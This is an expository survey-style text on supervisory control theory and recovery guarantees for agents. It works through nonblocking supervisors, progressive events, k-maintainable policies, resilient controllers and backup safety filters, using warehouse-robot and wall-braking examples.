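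The standard algorithm handles this conflict by alternating between two steps, as the planner does in the warehouse. It deletes states from which an uncontrollable event leads to a violation, then deletes states with no path to a marked state. An appendix to the paper by Ehlers and colleagues gives a simpler algorithm that searches for paths only once, at the start, and so misses loops. In the warehouse with two chargers, it would approve position 4 as a starting point, even though the robot could never get back to the dock from there.

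### Why there is a single least restrictive supervisor

A supervisor could satisfy the warehouse specification by confining the robot to positions 0 and 1, but this would block many harmless trips. Engineers usually look for the least restrictive supervisor, which allows everything that any acceptable supervisor allows. Ehlers and colleagues prove that if an acceptable supervisor exists, a unique least restrictive one does too.

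The proof combines two safe, nonblocking supervisors into a third that allows a run whenever at least one of the two allows the whole run.

- The combination is safe, because each of its runs is also a run under one of the two originals.
- It is nonblocking. At any point in a run, one of the originals has allowed everything so far and also allows some continuation to a marked state. The combination allows the same continuation.
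- It never blocks an uncontrollable event, because neither original does.

The argument works for any number of supervisors, even infinitely many, so an engineer can in principle combine all the acceptable ones to get the least restrictive supervisor.

The "whole run" condition matters because two safe supervisors can become unsafe when combined event by event. Suppose one supervisor keeps the robot at the dock and leaves the door to the side room unblocked, since the robot never gets near it. Another lets the robot leave the dock but blocks the door. If the combination allowed every event that either supervisor allows, the robot could leave the dock and drive into the room. Ehlers and colleagues avoid this by making each supervisor block every controllable event once a run has gone beyond what that supervisor would have allowed.

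The least restrictive supervisor also needs no memory beyond the current state, once the model's states include everything the specification refers to. This is why two inequalities and a ban on the side room were enough for the warehouse. If the specification concerns sequences of events, the states must also include the monitors that track those sequences.

If the plant has n states and the automaton for the specification has m, the combined model has up to nm states. Each round of the standard algorithm may have to examine all of them and may delete only one, so the worst case takes time proportional to n²m². If every cycle in the plant passes through a marked state, the plant cannot loop forever without completing a task, so the worst-case time falls to nm.

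In practice, the difficulty is that n can be very large. *Extended Liveness Capabilities For Synthesis In CIF* (Beijloos, 2025) mentions a Dutch bridge whose supervisor has to deal with 8.4 × 10²⁵ possible states. CIF, the modelling language that this master's thesis extends, has a synthesis tool that describes sets of states with logical conditions, much as "b ≥ x" describes 35 states of the warehouse, rather than listing each state. With this method, the number of states is a poor guide to the amount of computation. In one comparison of CIF models, a waterway lock with about 6 × 10³² states took 47,500 basic operations on the data structure that stores these conditions, while a machine that handles silicon wafers, with only 530,000 states, took 347 million.

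The tool outputs extra conditions on controllable events. In one of Beijloos's examples, a counter x starts at 0 and must stay below 10. A controllable event adds 1 to x, and an uncontrollable event can complete the task only while x is 6 or 7. Blocking the increase at 9 would be enough to keep x below 10, but the machine can never complete its task once x reaches 8. The tool therefore blocks the increase at 7.

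### Reactive synthesis

Computer scientists developed a different method for generating controllers, called reactive synthesis. It starts from a temporal-logic formula and a list of input and output signals, and looks for a controller that satisfies the formula whatever inputs arrive. Researchers treat the problem as a game between the controller and its environment, in which a correct controller is a winning strategy.

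A formula can look reasonable even though no controller can guarantee it. In Ehlers and colleagues' reactive synthesis version of the coffee machine, every press of the button must start two steps of grinding, followed by three steps of brewing without grinding. If a customer presses the button in steps 1 and 2, the machine must not grind in step 3 because of the first press, but must grind then because of the second. The controller cannot prevent the second press, so it cannot satisfy the formula. The designer can let the machine delay the next cup, or assume that customers do not press the button while the machine is running.

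Reactive synthesis usually returns a single working controller, whichever it finds, because there may be no least restrictive one. Suppose the warehouse robot, without the worker, must visit position 4 again and again. One correct controller lets it charge at most once before each trip, and another at most twice. For any limit, a more permissive controller allows one more charge. Combining all of these controllers would allow the robot to charge forever and never set off.

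The proof that combining supervisors works fails here because the requirement concerns infinite runs. No controller that meets the requirement allows the whole endless charging run, although each finite part of it is allowed by some such controller. Nonblocking avoids this problem because it depends only on what can still happen after each finite run. If the requirement is that the robot *can* always reach position 4, a least restrictive supervisor exists, namely the one that keeps the robot in the 35 states.

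Ehlers and colleagues use this fact to connect the two fields. They show how to translate the basic problem of supervisory control, in polynomial time, into reactive synthesis for a formula of the form AG EF marked. More complicated CTL formulas can again have several competing solutions. In Beijloos's example, one controllable event sets a variable to 0 and another sets it to 1, and the system must always be able to reach a point after which the variable never changes. If the supervisor allows both events, the variable can always change again. The supervisor can solve this by blocking either event, and neither choice is less restrictive than the other.

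Reactive synthesis and supervisor synthesis also differ in running time. Ehlers and colleagues report that, for most temporal logics, reactive synthesis takes time at least exponential in the length of the formula, and much of that time comes from translating the formula into an automaton. Supervisor synthesis takes time polynomial in the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. Reactive synthesis is much faster for some restricted formulas. Ehlers and colleagues cite work on robot motion planning that uses a fragment of LTL called GR(1), for which the time is polynomial in the number of regions of the workspace.

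The choice of method depends partly on who makes the decisions. A supervisor suits an agent that already has its own planner, because it removes dangerous options and lets the planner choose among the rest. If the designer needs a guarantee that the robot will make the trip, some part of the system must choose that trip, since a supervisor only permits it.

### When the robot can return but may not

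Nonblocking requires only that a path to completion exist. Ware and Malik, in *Supervisory Control with Progressive Events* (2014), point out that in a finite system it guarantees completion only under a fairness assumption: any event that is possible infinitely often will eventually happen. An agent that keeps choosing other events violates this assumption.

An agent with unlimited power could drive back and forth forever without returning, even while its path home stayed open. In the warehouse, the battery happens to prevent this. Every action in the corridor uses a unit of charge, and the supervisor blocks any action that would leave too little charge to return, so a robot that keeps acting has to reach the dock within eight steps.

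Ware and Malik examined a related weakness, which is that the path may depend on an event the designer never meant to rely on. In their first example, a computer plays a board game against an opponent, and the supervisor must ensure that the game can always end in a win for the computer or a draw. This works until the model includes a reset button that the environment can press at any time. The supervisor may then let the computer make moves that lead inevitably to defeat in the current game, because a reset could always start a new game that ends well.

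Their other example is a manufacturing cell, in which a robot carries workpieces between conveyors and a machine that makes two types of product. A user chooses the type with a switch. After a change, the cell may deliver at most one more product of the old type until the user changes the switch again. The least restrictive supervisor lets the machine make either type at any time. If it makes the wrong one, the supervisor holds back delivery until the user changes the switch. This is nonblocking because the user *could* change the switch, but the cell ignores the user's choice and waits for a different one.

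Ware and Malik solve this by labelling some events as progressive. Only progressive events may be on the path that shows a system to be nonblocking. Formally, every event sequence s that the system can produce must have a continuation t, made up only of progressive events, such that s followed by t ends in a marked state. In their examples, the reset and the switch are non-progressive. The new supervisor for the manufacturing cell stops the machine from producing a workpiece while another is on its way out.

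The algorithm changes only in the path test, where the backward search now follows only progressive events. The safety test still considers every uncontrollable event. An event such as a push from the worker can therefore make a state unsafe, but the path test never counts it as part of a path home.

Suppose the worker in the warehouse can also pull the robot out of the side room, leaving it at position 3 with a full battery. Under ordinary nonblocking, all 40 states in the safe set remain, because the room now has a path to the dock. The supervisor would let the robot drive to (3, 1) and wait in the room until someone came. If the worker's actions are non-progressive, the path test removes the room as before, leaving the planner with 24 states again.

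The same change reveals the problem with Liu and colleagues' supervised robot, which relied on a disturbance to reach its goal. Location 1 fails the path test if disturbances are non-progressive.

A unique least restrictive supervisor still exists, because the argument about combining supervisors still holds when every path uses only progressive events. Ware and Malik also report that the new condition does not increase the complexity of checking or synthesis. But the designer must choose the labels well. If the designer labels the worker's help as progressive, the old problem returns.

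An earlier alternative, "nonblocking under control", was meant to settle the question automatically. It assumes that a controller sends its commands quickly, so an uncontrollable event can contribute to the path only in states where no controllable event is possible. Whether an event can contribute therefore depends on what the supervisor has blocked. Ware and Malik give an example in which two acceptable supervisors combine into an unacceptable one. There is then no least restrictive solution, a problem that fixed labels avoid.

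Progressive events address only part of the objection. They can ensure that the way back does not depend on rare events or outside help, but whether the agent takes it still depends on its policy.

### Requiring several ways back

Plain nonblocking also fails when an agent must be able to return to more than one place. Rijkswaterstaat, which manages the main Dutch waterways and roads, uses CIF to develop supervisors for waterway locks. Its engineers tried a new rule to prevent both ends of a lock from being open at once, under which the upper gate's opening mechanism must never be active while a sensor shows the lower gate open. CIF produced a supervisor that met all the usual requirements, but during validation the engineers found that the lock could reach states from which a gate could no longer open.

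The engineers wanted a gate to be able to open and close, so they marked both the open and closed positions. The nonblocking requirement only guarantees a path to *some* marked state, so the supervisor satisfied it even though the gate could only ever be closed. They needed a separate guarantee for each position: (AG EF open) ∧ (AG EF closed).

In the thesis, Beijloos compared two ways of adding such guarantees to CIF. One changes the algorithm so that each round runs the usual backward search from the marked states, then another for each additional requirement. The tool keeps only the states that every search reaches, deletes any state from which uncontrollable events could lead to a deleted one, and starts the next round. The idea comes from earlier work on "multitasking" supervisors, which gives each task a colour and requires every colour to remain reachable. Beijloos's version accepts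 any condition on the model's variables in place of a colour.

The other approach leaves the algorithm unchanged and adds a small automaton to the model for each condition φ that must stay reachable. The automaton has two locations, "good" and "waiting", and only "good" is marked. An artificial uncontrollable event, t, can move it from "good" to "waiting" at any time, but can move it back only in a state where φ holds. The combined system is marked only when all its automata are in marked locations, so after t moves the automaton to "waiting", the system must reach a state where φ holds before it can be marked again. The supervisor cannot block t, so it must always keep a path to such a state open. Ordinary nonblocking of the enlarged model therefore enforces AG EF φ for the original model.

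Beijloos proved that this construction is correct and tested both approaches on 15 models that represent or are inspired by real machines. The changed algorithm was on average 7.6 times as fast and used 1.2 times less memory. Each extra automaton can double the number of states, whereas an extra search works on the original states. CIF adopted the changed algorithm in version 10.0, where a designer writes each requirement as a one-line annotation.

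Suppose both chargers in the warehouse belong to the return set, and the worker can still push the robot into the side room from position 3. Under plain nonblocking, a supervisor exists for a robot that starts at either charger, because the robot always has a path to the charger on its side. If the designer instead requires a separate guarantee that the robot can always reach *each* charger, the path tests delete every state, since no safe route passes position 3. The planner then reports that no supervisor exists, and the designer learns before running the robot that the door has to be locked.

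## Recovering when faults and outside events interfere

A supervisor can keep an agent in states from which it can return, but disturbances may repeatedly interrupt the return. Whether the agent still gets back depends on how much damage the disturbances can do and how often they happen.

### Self-stabilization, closure and convergence

In 1974 Edsger Dijkstra described networks of simple machines, each of which sees only its own state and its neighbours' states. The designer labels some states of the whole network "legitimate", and every move from a legitimate state must lead to another. The network is self-stabilizing if it always reaches a legitimate state after finitely many moves, whatever state it starts in and whichever machine moves next. Its ordinary rules therefore repair any fault that scrambles the machines' states, without separate error handling.

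Most agents cannot recover from every state. The warehouse robot, for example, can do nothing once its battery is flat in the corridor. In 1993 Anish Arora and Mohamed Gouda proposed a definition that covers only the states particular faults can cause. As Baral and colleagues summarise it, the definition uses a set S of correct states and a set T that contains all of S and usually more. It has two conditions:

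- Closure: no step of the program leads out of S or out of T.
- Convergence: every run of the program that starts in T reaches S.

The program tolerates a class of faults if some T meets both conditions and no fault in the class leads out of T.

Suppose the warehouse robot's recovery program moves it towards the dock and charges it there. Let S contain only (0, 8), the dock with a full battery, and let T be the 35 states with b ≥ x. The program never takes the robot out of either set, and it brings the robot to (0, 8) from any state in T within five steps. If a fault rolls the robot one position towards the dock, b ≥ x still holds, so the program tolerates that fault.

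A fault that rolls the robot away from the dock, however, takes it from (2, 2) to (3, 2), which is outside T. If this fault can happen at any position and any number of times, no other choice of T helps, because the fault can undo every move towards the dock until the battery is flat.

Convergence covers only the program's own steps. While faults continue, the system stays within T, from which it can still recover, but it may not return to S until the faults stop for long enough. An agent in an environment with frequent outside events needs a recovery guarantee that accounts for these interruptions.

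### What k-maintainability promises

An agent cannot always promise to restore a condition eventually, as the example of the overflowing inbox showed. In *A Polynomial-time Algorithm for Constructing k-Maintainable Policies*, Baral and Eiter use the example of a cleaner to illustrate a more reasonable promise, called k-maintainability, that the room will be clean within k steps if nobody interferes during those steps.

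The formal definition starts from a policy, a set of starting states, a set of goal states and a list of the environment actions possible in each state. Checking the policy takes three steps:

1. Collect every state the system can get into from the starting states when the agent follows the policy and the environment may act at any time.
2. From each of these states, follow the policy alone for up to k steps, including every possible result of an uncertain action.
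3. The policy k-maintains the goal if every one of these runs contains a goal state.

The environment may interrupt any number of times. If it acts when the agent is one step from the goal, the resulting state is also in the collection from step 1, so the agent again needs at most k undisturbed steps to reach the goal.

Ordinary temporal logic cannot express this promise unless the states record who acted. Baral and colleagues label a state interfered when the system enters it through an environment action. In LTL, the promise then becomes G F≤k(interfered ∨ goal), which means that the goal or another interruption is always at most k steps away. This formula is slightly looser than the definition because it allows one extra step after an interruption.

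Although the definition does not mention banned states, a designer can ban a state by removing all the agent's actions there. A non-goal state with no actions fails the check in step 3, so no k-maintaining policy lets the system enter it. The warehouse robot's flat-battery states already work this way.

### Two buffers

Baral and colleagues illustrate the definition with an agent that moves items from an input buffer to a work buffer and processes them there. Each buffer holds up to three items, so there are 16 states, written (i, j) for i items in the input buffer and j in the work buffer. In one step, the agent can move an item forward, move one back, or process one, which removes it. The environment can add an item to the input buffer whenever there is room.

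Suppose the agent must keep the input buffer empty, and its policy is to move an item forward whenever it can and otherwise process one. The environment starts by adding two items. From then on, it adds another often enough that the system ends up going round a loop:

(1, 2) → (2, 2) → (1, 3) → (1, 2)

The environment repeatedly adds an item, then the agent moves one forward and processes one. The input buffer is never empty again. Every other policy can fail in a similar way, so no policy can guarantee that the buffer is "always eventually empty".

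If the environment pauses, however, the agent can empty the input buffer in at most six steps, so the policy 6-maintains an empty input buffer. The worst state is (3, 3), where the agent has to process three items to make room and move three forward. Emptying both buffers from (3, 3) takes nine steps, because each item in the input buffer needs a move and a processing step, while each item in the work buffer needs only processing.

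The policy also affects k by changing which states an interruption can produce. Suppose both buffers start empty, and the agent always processes any item in the work buffer before it moves another one forward. The work buffer then never holds more than one item. The worst state is (3, 1), from which the agent can empty both buffers in seven steps instead of nine.

Some goals need no pause. If the agent only has to bring the input buffer back to at most two items, it can always do so within two steps, because the environment cannot add anything to a full buffer.

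### Why a path back is not enough

The buffer example also shows how k-maintainability differs from the path-back property. Suppose the goal is (0, 3), with an empty input buffer and a full work buffer. AG EF (0, 3) is true because, from any state, the agent can process everything, the environment can add three items, and the agent can move them forward. But the agent cannot create items, so it can never reach (0, 3) by itself from empty buffers, and no policy k-maintains this goal for any k.

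AG EF counts the environment's actions as possible steps on the way back, whereas k-maintainability counts only the agent's. K-maintainability also sets a deadline and requires the agent to reach the goal whatever results its actions have. A k-maintaining policy therefore guarantees the path-back property in every state the system can reach, but the reverse does not hold. Ware and Malik's progressive events can also rule out help from the environment.

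### Constructing a policy with Horn clauses

A planner that searches for a k-maintaining policy by trying actions one at a time may have to backtrack when it discovers that the environment can push the agent from a promising state into a hopeless one. The first published algorithm, by Nakamura and colleagues, produced only correct policies but could miss one that existed. Baral and Eiter developed a polynomial-time method that always finds a policy if there is one.

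The method translates the problem into logical statements. The obvious translation uses statements of the form "from state s, the agent can reach the goal within i steps". If such a statement is true of a non-goal state, the agent can reach the goal within i − 1 steps from at least one of the next states. This rule doesn't specify which one, and solving a large set of rules with such alternatives can take exponential time.

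Baral and Eiter avoid the alternatives by writing rules for failure instead of success. A state s "fails at i" if the agent cannot count on reaching the goal from s within i of its own steps. If all the next states fail at i − 1, then s fails at i. This rule is a Horn clause, which has at most one conclusion. A program can solve a set of Horn clauses quickly by applying them until nothing new follows.

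When every action has a single certain result, the method needs five rules:

1. Every state outside the goal fails at 0.
2. A state outside the goal fails at i if every state the agent can move to from there fails at i − 1. If the agent has no actions there, the state fails at every i.
3. A state fails at k if the environment can take the system from there to a state that fails at k.
4. A state that fails at i + 1 also fails at i.
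5. If a starting state fails at k, no policy exists.

Together, rules 3 and 4 eliminate any state from which the environment can push the agent into a hopeless state, even if the eliminated state is one step from the goal.

Baral and Eiter's small example has six states. The agent starts at b and must reach h within k = 3 steps. It can take the long route b → c → d → h or the shortcut b → f → h. At f, however, the environment can push it into g, which has no exit. The rules then give the following results:

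- By rule 1, every state except h fails at 0.
- By rule 2, g fails at 1, 2 and 3 because the agent has no actions there.
- By rule 3, f fails at 3 because the environment can push the agent into g. By rule 4, f also fails at 2 and 1.
- By rule 2, c fails at 1 because d fails at 0, and b fails at 1 because c and f both fail at 0.
- By rule 2, b fails at 2 because c and f both fail at 1.

Nothing else follows. State d does not fail at 1, because h is one step away. So c does not fail at 2, and b does not fail at 3. The planner finds the smallest number at which each state does not fail. This number is 1 for d, 2 for c and 3 for b. The planner then builds the policy by picking actions that lower this number, and the agent takes the long route. If k were 2, the starting state would fail at 2, and the planner would report that no policy exists.

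If actions have uncertain results, the method classifies actions as failing, as well as states. An action fails if any of its possible results fails, and a state fails if all its actions fail.

In the warehouse with the worker, the rules leave the same 24 states as the safety and path tests. The robot can reach the dock from any of these states in at most two undisturbed steps, so it can 2-maintain the dock.

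The method takes time proportional to k times the size of the model. If the deadline doesn't matter, k can be the number of states, since a longer limit never helps. Baral and colleagues also give a faster algorithm for this case, but as printed it searches for paths to the goal only once, so it can miss loops, like Ehlers and colleagues' simpler algorithm. The Horn clauses don't miss them, because a state whose only remaining action leads back to itself fails at every i.

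### How hard the problem is

Baral and colleagues also worked out how the difficulty depends on whether the designer's model lists every state separately or describes states with variables, such as "door open" and "battery low". With 30 yes-or-no variables, a short description covers about a billion states.

| | States listed | States described by variables |
|---|---|---|
| The environment can act | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
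| The environment cannot act, and actions have uncertain results | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| The environment cannot act, and actions have certain results | NL-complete | PSPACE-complete |

A P-complete problem is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, so computer scientists doubt that using many processors would make it much faster to solve. An EXPTIME-complete problem provably needs exponential time in the worst case. Computer scientists believe the classes in the bottom row are easier.

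The problem remains P-complete or EXPTIME-complete even with a one-step recovery deadline (k = 1), deterministic results and a single environment action. The environment can require many one-step recoveries in a row, so the planner still has to look far ahead.

Baral and colleagues tested several implementations on larger versions of the buffer example, using a PC with a 2.53 GHz Pentium 4 processor and 512 MB of memory. The agent had to empty both buffers, starting with three items in the input buffer and five in the work buffer. Each test in this table has a solution:

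| Method | Capacity 20, k = 45 | Capacity 30, k = 65 |
|---|---|---|
| General logic solver (zChaff) | 897 seconds | Out of memory |
| Horn clauses with a logic-programming solver (DLV) | 12 seconds | Out of memory |
| Direct algorithm in Java | 161 seconds | 1,319 seconds |
| Compact rules with variables (DLV) | 4 seconds | 18 seconds |

The general solver took about three seconds to solve the smaller problem, after 894 seconds spent writing out the clauses. The direct algorithm took 22 minutes on a model with 961 states, which Baral and colleagues attribute partly to inefficient data structures. The compact rules did much better. These tests show that the choice of implementation matters a great deal, but they cover only one simple problem and don't show that the method can handle a realistic robot.

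### A robot that can lose charge

K-maintainability works for the buffers because the agent can repair anything the environment does. But the robot cannot replace a lost unit of battery charge until it gets back to the dock.

Suppose a fault can drain one extra unit of charge, at most once per trip, at any point in the corridor. Without the fault, a robot that leaves with a full battery reaches position x with 8 − x units and needs x of them to return. It now has to keep one more in reserve, so it can visit position x only if

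8 − x − 1 ≥ x.

The farthest shelf it can visit is therefore at position 3 instead of 4. At position 4 it would have four units left, and losing one would leave it with a flat battery at position 1 on the way home. At position 3 it has five units left, so it can lose one and still reach the dock with one to spare.

To enforce this limit, the designer adds a flag r to the state, which is 1 if the loss could still happen on this trip and 0 if it has already happened. The loss is an uncontrollable event that takes (x, b, 1) to (x, b − 1, 0). The same tests that gave the rule b ≥ x now give b ≥ x + r in the corridor. The supervisor lets the robot move away from the dock only if b ≥ x + 2 + r, which stops it at position 3 on a trip from the dock.

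If up to m losses can happen per trip, the condition becomes 8 − x − m ≥ x, so the farthest shelf the robot can safely reach is at (8 − m)/2, rounded down. The limit is position 3 for one or two losses and position 2 for three or four. With seven, the robot can't safely leave the dock.

If the number of losses is unlimited, the only safe policy is to stay at the dock. Once the robot reaches position 1, repeated losses can drain its battery before it moves again. Undisturbed time afterwards does not help, because the robot can no longer act.

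Every recovery guarantee therefore depends on some limit on what faults can do, though not necessarily on how many occur. In the buffer example, the environment can add items forever, but it can never put more than three in the input buffer. Limiting how often faults occur can also be enough. If the warehouse robot loses at most one unit after each move, it can visit position 2 and return, using four units for the moves and losing at most three in the corridor.

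In 2004, Rune Jensen, Manuela Veloso and Randal Bryant described plans that tolerate up to n errors. Baral and colleagues suggest that these plans are easier to construct than k-maintaining policies, because the planner can count the errors and needs only an ordinary plan once all n have happened. A k-maintaining policy must always allow for another interruption.

### Finding the largest tolerable disturbance

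Designers often do not know how severe the faults will be, but they can work out how much disturbance the agent could tolerate. For the warehouse robot, rearranging the inequality gives m ≤ 8 − 2x, so the robot can tolerate up to four losses on a trip to position 2 and none on a trip to position 4.

*Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ait Si, Das and colleagues, 2025) covers systems whose state varies continuously. At each step, an unknown disturbance changes every coordinate of the state by at most ε. Given a starting point, a specification with a fixed time limit and a type of controller, the method looks for the controller that satisfies the specification under the largest possible ε. This ε is the system's resilience.

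The controller has to work for infinitely many sequences of disturbances. For linear systems with linear controllers, the researchers use Farkas' lemma to replace these conditions with a finite set of equations and inequalities. A numerical solver then chooses the controller's settings and ε together.

In one case study, a robot starts at (0, 0.2) and moves on a plane. Its next position is the sum of its current position, its chosen movement and a disturbance. It must be in one rectangle at step 2 and in another from step 4 to step 6, and must never leave a larger area. The controller uses the same linear formula at every step to compute the movement from the current position.

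The best controller the solver found tolerates disturbances of up to 0.0686 per coordinate at each step. In 100 simulated runs within that limit, the robot always met the specification. In a run with larger disturbances, it missed the first rectangle at step 2.

A 2026 extension of this work, *Resilient and Effort-Optimal Controller Synthesis under Temporal Logic Specifications*, gives a figure of 0.0458 for a robot that fixes all its movements in advance. This robot cannot correct for earlier disturbances, so after six steps they can total as much as 6ε. The second rectangle is 0.55 high, which leaves at most 0.275 on either side of its centre, and 0.275 divided by 6 is about 0.0458.

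A more flexible controller could do much better than either. With no limit on its movements, the robot could aim for the centre of the next rectangle at every step and cancel all the earlier disturbances. Only the latest one would remain, so the robot could tolerate 0.275, four times the reported maximum of 0.0686. No controller could do better, because none can correct a disturbance before it happens. The reported maximum therefore applies only to one simple type of controller.

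The extension also measures how large the movements have to be. Without disturbances, the robot can meet the specification with movements of at most 0.25 per coordinate. To tolerate disturbances of 0.0686, it needs movements of up to 1.001. Tolerating 0.053 requires movements of up to 0.559, so the robot can keep about 77% of its resilience with 56% of the control effort.

For nonlinear systems, the method tests a random sample of disturbance sequences instead of covering them all. In a car-following example, 500 samples gave 99% confidence that the probability of a new sample violating the specification was less than 4.6%. This is much weaker than a guarantee that a banned event never happens, and it depends on real disturbances following the same distribution as the samples.

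### How much margin a finished controller has

In *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers*, Ait Si, Girard and Saoud (2026) compute how much extra disturbance an existing controller can handle. Their method applies to controllers built on a grid, which divides a continuous state space into a finite number of cells. For a safety specification, an action's margin is the distance between the states the action could lead to and the edge of the safe set.

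An earlier method by the same researchers required each action to keep leading to the same cells as before. This was stricter than necessary, since a different cell is fine if it is also safe. The requirement also meant that a finer grid usually gave a smaller margin.

The researchers compared the two methods on a simple moving object that has to keep its position and velocity within set ranges. With five possible control inputs and 1,600 cells, the largest margin over all states and actions was 0.118 under the earlier method and 0.899 under the new one. With 12,800 cells, the earlier method's largest margin fell to 0.031 and the new method's rose to 1.5, which is 48 times as large. Near the edge of the safe set, the margin shrinks to zero under either method, so in practice the smallest margin along the agent's route is the one that matters.

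The new method also covers goals such as reaching a region or visiting it repeatedly. A disturbance could stop the agent from making progress toward these goals even if it stays in the safe set, so the margin must also ensure that each step still brings the agent closer to them.

When several actions are acceptable, the researchers' controller picks the one with the largest margin. This works in their examples because the specification already includes the task. In the warehouse, the margin b − x is largest at the dock with a full battery, so a robot that only had to stay safe and maximise its margin would never leave the dock.

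## Backup controllers for machines that move

The warehouse planner finds the safe set by deleting states one at a time, which works because the robot has only 46 of them. A real vehicle's position and speed vary continuously, so it has infinitely many states. It also has momentum, so a crash can become unavoidable well before the vehicle hits anything. For most such machines, computing the whole safe set takes too long. Engineers instead choose one recovery manoeuvre they trust, such as braking to a stop, and keep checking that it would still work.

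### A robot heading for a wall

Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, illustrates the problem with a robot driving straight at a wall. Let p be its distance from the wall, s its speed towards the wall and a its strongest braking. The robot needs s²/(2a) to stop, so it is safe only if

p ≥ s²/(2a).

A robot moving at 4 m/s, with brakes that can slow it at 2 m/s², needs 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 m to stop. If a wall is only 3 m away, the robot will hit it at 2 m/s even under full braking. If the robot were moving at 2 m/s instead, it would need only 1 m to stop.

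This inequality serves the same purpose as b ≥ x in the warehouse. Control theorists often call the safe set the "viability kernel" and the collision-free states outside it "inevitable collision states".

### Computing the safe set for continuous motion

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates, for every state, the smallest distance the machine will ever be from an obstacle if it acts as well as it can. For the robot approaching the wall, this value is p − s²/(2a), the gap that remains after an emergency stop. At 4 m/s, the value is 1 m if the robot is 5 m away and −1 m if it is 3 m away. The safe set contains the states whose value is zero or more. If the model includes disturbances, the calculation assumes the worst ones.

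Most machines have no such simple formula, so a computer lays a grid over the states and gives each grid point a starting value equal to its distance from the nearest obstacle. It then works backwards in small time steps. At each step, a point's new value is the smaller of that distance and the best value the machine can secure over the next step. The computer repeats this until the values stop changing. The method resembles the warehouse safety test, but it lowers values instead of making deletions.

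The grid makes the method hard to scale. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points and six need a trillion. Derajić puts the practical limit at about five or six variables, and even small problems take seconds to minutes. A standard drone model has 12 variables. Each solution also applies to only one arrangement of obstacles, so a robot that discovers a new obstacle would have to solve the problem again. Neural networks trained on such solutions give faster answers, but their errors weaken the guarantee.

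A control barrier function avoids the grid if the designer can supply a suitable formula, h. This formula must be zero or more throughout the set of states that the machine should stay in. In every state, the machine must also have a command that keeps h from falling too fast. A common limit is γh per second, where γ is a constant that the designer chooses. As the machine nears the edge of the set, h approaches zero, so the limit tightens until h may not fall at all. A safety filter changes each command from the normal controller as little as possible to respect this limit.

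For the wall, the designer can use h = p − s²/(2a). The limit then requires braking of at least a(1 − γh/s). With γ = 1 per second and a speed of 4 m/s, the filter imposes these limits:

| Distance from the wall | h | What the filter requires |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 6 | The robot may accelerate by up to 1 m/s² |
| 8 m | 4 | The robot may hold its speed |
| 6 m | 2 | Braking of at least 1 m/s² |
| 4 m | 0 | Full braking, 2 m/s² |

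A robot set to hold its speed has to start braking just after the 8 m point, although it could safely wait until 4 m. Raising γ to 4 delays the braking until 5 m, but leaves less room for error.

Finding a valid h is hard. The distance p does not work because it falls at the rate s, which the brakes cannot change instantly. With γ = 4, the limit would allow the robot to continue at 4 m/s until it was 1 m from the wall, when no command could prevent a collision. The Hamilton-Jacobi value is a natural candidate for h, but computing it requires the grid again. When no available command satisfies the limit, practical filters choose one that violates it slightly, and the guarantee no longer holds.

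### Backup policies and recoverable sets

A backup policy is a trusted recovery policy that takes over when the normal controller can no longer be shown to be safe. Its recoverable set contains the states from which it reaches the return set without entering a banned state. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, add a time horizon T. The policy must avoid banned states for T seconds and end with the machine in the return set. It must also keep the machine in the return set and be able to bring it back from any state just outside it.

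For the robot approaching the wall, the backup policy could be to brake fully and then stand still. The return set contains every state in which the robot is at rest in front of the wall. Stopping from 4 m/s takes 2 seconds, so with T = 2 the recoverable set contains every safe state up to that speed. With T = 1.5, it excludes any approach faster than 3 m/s, however far away the wall is. A gentler policy that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 8 m instead of 4 m to stop from 4 m/s.

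The recoverable set is therefore only part of the safe set, and a poor backup policy makes it smaller. But the computer can check whether a state is recoverable by simulating one manoeuvre from it, without a grid over all the other states.

Pairing two controllers goes back at least to the Simplex architecture, which Seto, Krogh and colleagues proposed in 1998 for safely upgrading control systems while they were running. Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, describe the architecture as separating an unverified controller, which provides the performance, from a verified backup. Engineers can then install a new controller without proving it safe, provided they can trust the backup and the rule for switching to it.

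### Three ways to decide when to intervene

Kim and colleagues compared three filters that use a backup policy. The filters differ in what they simulate and in what they do when the simulation fails.

The backup control barrier function builds h from the simulation. The computer simulates the backup policy from the current state and records how far each point on the path is from a banned state and how far inside the return set the path ends. The smallest of these margins is h. The filter limits how fast each margin can shrink and picks the command closest to the normal one that meets these limits. It changes the normal command whenever that command would break a limit, usually only slightly. It uses the backup policy only for these calculations and does not hand control to it.

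Model predictive shielding chooses between the normal controller and the backup policy at regular intervals. It simulates the normal controller for one interval, followed by the backup policy. If this path avoids banned states and ends in the return set, the normal controller runs for that interval. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over immediately. For example, if the interval is 0.1 seconds and the robot is approaching the wall at a steady 4 m/s, it will travel 0.4 m before the next check and then need 4 m to stop. The filter therefore switches to the backup if the wall is less than 4.4 m away. The backup still works then because the previous check simulated it from the state the robot is now in.

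Gatekeeper runs the same simulation with different switching times, starting with the longest allowed and working down until a path passes the test. If the robot is 10 m from the wall, for example, the normal controller can safely continue for 1.5 seconds before the backup has to brake. Gatekeeper can reuse this result for several intervals without searching again. It hands control to the backup policy only if no switching time passes.

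In front of a wall, the last two filters brake at the same point, because waiting only makes the stop harder. They differ when the backup manoeuvre would fail now but work a moment later. Suppose the robot must never stop in front of a fire door, which takes up the stretch of corridor from 10 m to 12 m. The robot is at 5.6 m, travelling at 4 m/s:

- Model predictive shielding simulates 0.1 seconds of normal driving and then a stop. The robot would come to rest at 10 m, in front of the door, so the filter brakes immediately and the robot stops at 9.6 m.
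- Gatekeeper also tries longer delays. If the robot drives on for 0.7 seconds before braking, it stops at 12.4 m, beyond the door. Gatekeeper therefore lets it continue.

Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper never intervenes in a state where model predictive shielding would not. If model predictive shielding accepts a state, switching to the backup controller after one interval is safe. Gatekeeper also checks that delay, as long as its search covers at least one interval, so it accepts the state too. The proof compares the filters in the same state, so it does not cover the total number of interventions over a trip. Once the filters make different decisions, the robots they control are in different places.

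The extra freedom adds a risk. Between 6 m and 8 m, the robot can't brake fully without stopping in front of the door, so for half a second its recovery depends on the normal controller driving on as predicted. If the controller slows down unexpectedly, the robot may end up in a banned state. Gatekeeper therefore needs a good prediction of the normal controller as well as a reliable backup.

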